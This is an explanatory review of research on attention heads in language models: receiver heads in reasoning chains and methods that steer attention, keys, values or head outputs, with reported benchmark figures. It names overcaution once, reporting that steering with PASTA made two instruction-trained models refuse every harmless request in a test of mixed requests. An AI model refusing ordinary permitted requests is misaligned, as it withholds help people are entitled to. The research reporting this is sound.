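Reasoning models generate long chains of thought in which later sentences draw on earlier ones. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) looked for the sentences that matter most in 20 chains of thought by R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. The chains were one correct and one incorrect attempt at each of ten hard maths problems, and averaged 144 sentences.

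For every head, they measured how much attention each sentence received from sentences at least four places later. They computed the kurtosis of these values, which is high when a few are far from the rest. For example, the kurtosis is 8.1 if nine sentences receive 0.01 and a tenth receives 0.11, but only 1 if five receive 0.01 and five receive 0.11. They call heads with high kurtosis receiver heads.

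A receiver head attends to the same few sentences from many later points, which is different from having low entropy. A head that always attends to the previous token has very low entropy, but it treats every sentence alike, so it wouldn't count as a receiver head.

Receiver heads are fairly consistent. The heads' kurtosis on half of the problems correlated at 0.67 with their kurtosis on the other half. The top 16 heads also tended to attend to the same sentences, with an average correlation of 0.60 between pairs, compared with 0.45 for randomly chosen heads. Receiver heads attended most to sentences containing plans, doubts or checks of earlier work, and much less to calculations.

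Bogdan and colleagues compared this attention with two causal tests. In the first, resampling, they had the model continue 100 times from just before a sentence and 100 times from just after it. From the first set, they kept the continuations in which the replacement sentence meant something different, and measured how much the later text and the final answer changed. In the second, they blocked all attention to a sentence and measured how the model's predictions for later tokens changed.

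| Comparison | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Receiver-head attention and resampling | 0.22 |
| Receiver-head attention and attention masking | 0.19 |
| Attention masking and resampling | 0.20 |
| Attention masking and resampling, sentences under five apart | 0.34 |

The first correlation was positive in 18 of the 20 chains, so the association is real, though weak. The two causal tests also agree only weakly with each other, partly because they measure different things. Resampling includes indirect effects and is noisy, while masking gives the model an input unlike those in training. Attention and influence differed for self-checking sentences, which received a lot of attention from receiver heads but had relatively little effect on the final answer in the resampling test.

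The methods' results fit together better on one worked problem. The model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first multiplied five digits by four and got 20, then switched in sentence 13 to converting the number to decimal, which led to the right answer of 19. Resampling identified sentence 13 as the turning point. Receiver-head attention divided the later work into sensible stages, and masking linked the early answer of 20 to the sentences that pointed out and explained the discrepancy.

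A sentence's position in the text could explain some of the weak correlations. Later sentences spread their attention over more earlier ones, so each receives less, but later sentences are also closer on average to the text that follows them. Bogdan and colleagues found no sign that this invalidated their results, though their only correction was to ignore nearby sentences. Comparing sentences at similar positions would be a stronger check.

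Removing receiver heads had a modest effect. The intact model was right 64% of the time on 32 problems. Removing 128 of its 1,920 heads made no significant difference, whether they were receiver heads or random heads from the same layers. Accuracy fell to 28% when 512 receiver heads were removed and to 37% when 512 random heads were removed. Receiver heads matter somewhat more than others, but the model's reasoning doesn't depend on a handful of them. It is also unclear whether training for reasoning creates them. The most-attended sentences received 1.8 times as much attention in the reasoning model as in the base version of Qwen-14B, but there was no difference in a similar comparison with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

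*Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) uses receiver-head attention to decide which sentences in a chain of thought count as thought anchors. This takes much less compute than resampling, which generates hundreds of continuations, but the correlation between the two methods is 0.22, so resampling would not pick many of the sentences labeled this way.

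## Can changing attention in a few heads change the output?

Changing attention in a few heads can change the output, sometimes by a large amount. Researchers can steer a head while the model runs by changing its attention weights, which affects which tokens it draws information from, or by rescaling its output, which affects how much it contributes to later computation. RetMask, by contrast, retrains the model, and guided decoding with Lookback Lens only chooses among continuations the model has already generated.

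### Telling a model where to read

Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Tell Your Model Where to Attend*, introduced PASTA, which lets a user mark part of a prompt as important. They first steered attention in one head at a time on 1,000 examples from each of four tasks and measured the results. They then kept the heads that ranked near the top on every task. In LLaMA-7B, 53 heads ranked in the top 400 on all four tasks, compared with about 24 expected if the rankings were unrelated. Some heads are therefore useful to steer on several tasks, but the rankings overlap only moderately.

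In the chosen heads, PASTA multiplies the weight on every unmarked token by 0.01, then divides all the weights by their new total so that they sum to 1 again. Here is an example with four tokens:

| Token | Marked | Original weight | After scaling | After renormalising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First token | no | 0.60 | 0.006 | 0.06 |
| "Winnie" | no | 0.30 | 0.003 | 0.03 |
| "JSON" | yes | 0.08 | 0.080 | 0.73 |
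| "format" | yes | 0.02 | 0.020 | 0.18 |
| Total | | 1.00 | 0.109 | 1.00 |

The marked words' share of the weight rises from 0.10 to 0.92, and "JSON" still gets four times as much as "format". This head was mostly idle, with 0.6 of its weight on an attention sink, but steering makes it pass on whatever information is at the marked words. That could be one reason why steering every head in LLaMA-7B gave worse results on one task than no steering. Zhang and colleagues' own explanation is that steering every head suppresses other information the model needs.

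The tasks were to give a person's occupation in JSON (a structured data format), replace "he" and "she" with "they", identify an occupation from a biography, and use a new fact when the prompt also states the old one. These are LLaMA-7B's scores, in percent:

| Task | Plain prompt | Asterisks around the marked text | Three worked examples | PASTA, task not profiled | PASTA, task profiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
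| Valid JSON | 60.0 | 18.6 | 84.9 | 88.2 | 96.6 |
| Valid JSON with the right occupation | 54.9 | 12.7 | 73.6 | 49.1 | 85.1 |
| Pronouns | 71.8 | 39.1 | 59.1 | 83.7 | 96.4 |
| Occupation from biography | 87.4 | 90.6 | 88.8 | 93.5 | 95.3 |
| New fact | 58.5 | 57.7 | 87.5 | 98.8 | 99.6 |

The paper's main reported gain of 22 points over prompts with worked examples applies only when the profile includes the task being tested. Otherwise the gain is about 12 points.

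PASTA can also make a model follow the format at the expense of the content. In GPT-J, an older model, it raised the share of valid JSON from 28.8% to 91.5% but lowered the share with the right occupation from 25.1% to 18.6%. Rewording the instruction, without PASTA, raised the share with the right occupation to 50.3%. Across both models and the two instruction tasks, PASTA raised the average score from 47.9 to 83.5 with the original wording. Rewording alone achieved more than half of that gain, raising the score to 67.1, and combining the two raised it to 86.9.

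### Do newer models still need the help?

LLaMA-7B and GPT-J had no special training in following instructions, and PASTA has helped less on models that had such training. Venkateswaran and Contractor (2025), in *Spotlight Your Instructions*, tested seven of these instruction-trained models on IFEval, which checks requirements such as a minimum word count. On average, the models followed every instruction in 43% of prompts without steering and 44% with PASTA. On a test that mixes harmful and harmless requests, PASTA made two of the models refuse every harmless request.

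Their own method, SpotLight, raised the IFEval average to 0.51. It steers any head in which the instructions get less than a target share of the attention weight, usually 0.1. If they get 0.02, SpotLight multiplies their weights by 5 and renormalises, which brings the share to 0.1/(0.1 + 0.98), or 0.093. In long conversations, repeating the instructions at every turn prevented much of the decline in accuracy. SpotLight worked better, and combining the two worked best.

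Steering only one head or one layer often made Llama-3.1-8B worse, but steering the head with the same number in every layer usually helped. Head numbers are arbitrary, so the second method steers an arbitrary set of heads, one from each layer. Its success is hard to explain if only a few particular heads matter.

Guardieiro, Khare and colleagues (2025), in *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models*, use a simpler method, InstABoost. It adds a constant to the scores of the instruction's tokens in every head, which multiplies their weights by a fixed factor before renormalisation. They compared it with just giving Llama-3-8B the instruction:

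| Task type | No instruction | Instruction only | PASTA | SpotLight | InstABoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI persona | 0.160 | 0.860 | 0.885 | 0.790 | 0.925 |
| Emotional tone | 0.043 | 0.693 | 0.823 | 0.927 | 0.880 |
| Question answering | 0.590 | 0.625 | 0.560 | 0.580 | 0.625 |
| Avoiding toxicity | 0.050 | 0.640 | 0.580 | 0.580 | 0.620 |

Most of the improvement came from the instruction itself. Boosting attention helped with persona and tone, but no method beat the plain instruction on question answering or toxicity. Too much boosting can also leave the question unanswered. With a strong SpotLight setting, the model was asked to sound sad and define art, but it wrote about being sad and did not discuss art.

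Li, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Attention Steering for Prompt Highlighting*, edit the keys of marked tokens so that queries match them more strongly. They learn which directions to amplify by comparing the keys for the same text when the question is relevant to it and when it isn't. Their method, SEKA, edits only the heads whose keys shift most between the two cases. These are the scores for Qwen3-14B:

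| Task | Plain prompt | Asterisks | PASTA | SEKA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New fact | 37.6 | 45.5 | 76.8 | 98.9 |
| Occupation from biography | 85.2 | 90.9 | 88.5 | 90.3 |
| Pronouns | 98.4 | 98.9 | 91.0 | 98.7 |

Marking text with asterisks made LLaMA-7B much worse at the pronoun task in 2023, but here it worked slightly better than SEKA on two of the three tasks. On those two, a version of SEKA that adapts to each question beat asterisks by 0.3 and 1.0 points. SEKA's large gain was on the new-facts task, where the user marks the sentence that contains the answer. Deleting the old fact from the prompt might work just as well.

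The evidence for choosing particular heads is mixed. With random directions instead of learned ones, editing all the heads lowered Qwen3-4B's pronoun score to 42.0, compared with 90.4 when editing only the selected heads. On Qwen3-14B's new facts, editing all the heads scored higher than editing only the selected ones, at 95.3 compared with 86.3.

### Changing how much each position contributes

*Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (Zeng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes V-Steer, a method that keeps the attention weights fixed and scales the values. Suppose a developer's system prompt asks for answers in English and the user asks for French. The developer's instruction should take priority, but models often follow the user. V-Steer finds heads in which the user's instruction adds more to the logit of the first output token than the developer's does. In those heads, it multiplies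 the values for the developer's instruction by 3.5 and those for the user's instruction by 0.25.

Scaling a value has the same immediate effect as scaling its attention weight without renormalising, so the contributions from other positions don't change. Steering the attention weights made Llama-3.1-8B 2.4 times slower, while scaling values with V-Steer added about 1% to the running time.

In one set of tests, Llama-3.1-8B followed the developer's instruction 6.6% of the time. Adding "You must always follow this constraint" raised this to 10.8%, and V-Steer raised it to 85.6%. For the 70-billion-parameter model, the figures were 4.9%, 31.7% and 92.0%. These gains over rewording are much larger than those in the previous studies, though adding one sentence isn't a thorough attempt to improve the prompt.

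Steering every head in the smaller model worked about as well, at 86.3%, but raised the share of answers that collapsed into repetition from 0.02% to 0.29%. The choice of heads mainly reduced side effects. A simpler version that scales the whole system and user messages also reduced general ability, lowering the score on MMLU, the multiple-choice exam, from 66.1 to 57.6. A gentler setting lowered the score by only 1.9 points, but the model then followed the developer's instruction 60.6% of the time.

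### Head Pursuit

In *Head Pursuit*, Basile, Maiorca and colleagues (2025) aim to control a topic rather than emphasise part of a prompt. They look for heads whose outputs point towards particular words. For the concept of countries, they use the rows of the unembedding matrix for country names, each of which gives a name's direction. They find the name whose direction best matches a head's outputs over many prompts, fit the outputs with it, and look for another name that matches what remains. The head's score is the share of the variation in its outputs that these names account for after about 50 rounds.

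They suppress a concept by multiplying the output of the top heads by −1, and strengthen it by multiplying by 5. Reversing the sign is a stronger intervention than ablation, which sets the output to zero. If a head adds 3 nats to a word's logit, ablating the head lowers the logit by 3, while reversing the sign lowers it by 6.

In Mistral-7B, reversing eight of the 1,024 heads clearly lowered performance on trivia questions whose answer was a country. Performance on other questions fell more slowly as more heads were reversed. For comparison, reversing ten random sets with the same number of heads in each layer had little effect.

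They also used the method to reduce toxic language on two sets of prompts designed to provoke it. Reversing 16 heads lowered the number of toxic responses by 33% and 32%, and reversing 32 lowered it by 34% and 51%. Reversing 32 random heads raised the number by 13% on one set and lowered it by 5% on the other.

The table gives the frequency of concept words in LLaVA-NeXT-7B's image captions after changing 16 heads to increase or decrease that frequency, with caption quality in brackets. For both measures, 1 is the original level.

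| Concept | Suppressed | Random heads reversed | Strengthened | Random heads amplified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colours | 0.18 (0.91) | 1.15 (0.99) | 1.39 (0.92) | 1.02 (0.96) |
| Sentiments | 0.10 (0.98) | 1.32 (0.99) | 4.97 (0.90) | 0.88 (0.97) |
| Quantity | 0.10 (0.83) | 1.03 (0.99) | 1.50 (0.93) | 0.96 (0.93) |

Suppressing colours changed "a small dachshund wearing a pink sweater" to "a small dachshund wearing a sweater". Strengthening quantity changed "two women walking dogs" to "three people walking two dogs". The new caption has more number words, but they aren't necessarily correct.

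These controls are good evidence that the chosen heads have a specific effect, at least when the sets are small. Sixteen heads are 1.6% of the heads in this model. Changing larger sets can do general damage, especially in models with fewer heads. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, reversing 32 random heads cut accuracy on traffic signs to 38% of normal.

### Three to ten heads per concept

Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2025), in *From Concepts to Components*, also choose heads by what they write. Their Scalable Attention Module Discovery represents a concept as a vector $v_c$, which may be a feature from a sparse autoencoder or the average of the model's internal vectors on relevant prompts. A head's score is the average cosine similarity between its output and that vector,

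$$\text{score}(h) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{p \in D} \cos\big(a_h(p),\, v_c\big),$$

where $D$ is a set of prompts about the concept and $a_h(p)$ is what the head adds on prompt $p$. The top 3 to 10 heads form the concept's module, and a single number $s$ then multiplies the output of all of them.

The clearest result came from five heads associated with French in Gemma-2-2B. With $s = -1$, the share of French questions that the model answered in French fell from 85.35% to 1.66%. Steering with the original French feature reduced it to 3.98% at best.

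A "reasoning" module gave much smaller gains. Multiplying its output by 1.4 raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on school maths problems from 84.61% to 85.44%, and multiplying by 1.2 raised Gemma-7B's from 54.36% to 56.71%. Llama's gain is about 11 more correct answers out of 1,319, which could be due to chance. Su, Kempe and Ullrich also built the concept vector using the first 100 test questions, without their answers. Scores on common-sense and coding tests rose or fell by less than 2 points.

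Changing other modules had less specific effects. With the "San Francisco" heads reversed, Gemma included New York City, London and Chicago when asked for five cities in California. Multiplying the same heads by 10,000 made it repeat San Francisco. The main experiments have no random-head control. This matters most at such extreme settings, because almost any head could dominate the residual stream if its output were 10,000 times larger.

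### What does successful steering prove?

Changing the output by changing attention in a few heads shows that those heads can influence the output, but not that they normally produce it. Suppose a head usually adds 0.01 nats to the logit of "pink" while the rest of the model adds 3. Multiplying the head's output by 1,000 would add about 10 nats and make "pink" far more likely, although the head contributed almost nothing to the original prediction.

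Experiments on directions in the residual stream show that this is a practical problem. *Does the Model Use the Feature?* (2026) examined features that earlier work had used to control whether a model declines to answer for lack of knowledge. The steering added a vector about twice as long as the residual-stream vector. Swapping in feature values that occur on ordinary inputs transferred little of the behaviour. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) compared steering with a targeted edit to the part of the residual stream that held the model's current state. Steering produced the intended next state 64% of the time, and the targeted edit 80%. But the change made by steering was 2.19 times as large as the targeted edit and mostly outside the part that held the state.

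Reversing an attention head's output can create a vector that the head never produces on real text, so patching in the head's output from another prompt is a better test of what it normally contributes.

A head may be important even if editing it fails to steer the output. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026) studied sign errors in maths and found that several layers write the sign in a shared direction. When an edit misses some of these layers, they compensate for the change.

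Changing where heads attend can change which instruction a model follows. In Zeng and colleagues' example of a model obeying the user over the developer, attention was concentrated on the user's instruction. Shifting attention to the developer's instruction raised obedience to it from under 18% to between 58% and 79%. This doesn't show that attention caused the original failure, since a strong enough boost to attention might overcome a failure with another cause.

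It is a separate question whether anyone could have found the useful heads by looking at their attention patterns. The methods choose heads as follows:

| Method | What it changes | How it chooses heads |
|---|---|---|
| PASTA | Attention weights | Task results after steering each head |
| SpotLight, InstABoost | Attention weights | Steers every head |
| SEKA | Keys | How far keys shift when the text becomes relevant |
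| V-Steer | Values | Contribution to the first output token's logit |
| Head Pursuit | Head output | Match with concept words |
| Scalable Attention Module Discovery | Head output | Match with a concept vector |

None of these methods chooses heads from attention patterns alone. SEKA comes closest because it uses keys, which help determine where a head attends. V-Steer's measure combines attention with values. PASTA changes only attention, but Zhang and colleagues had to steer each head and measure the results to find which ones to use. RetMask chooses heads by where they attend, but it needs planted answers to do so.
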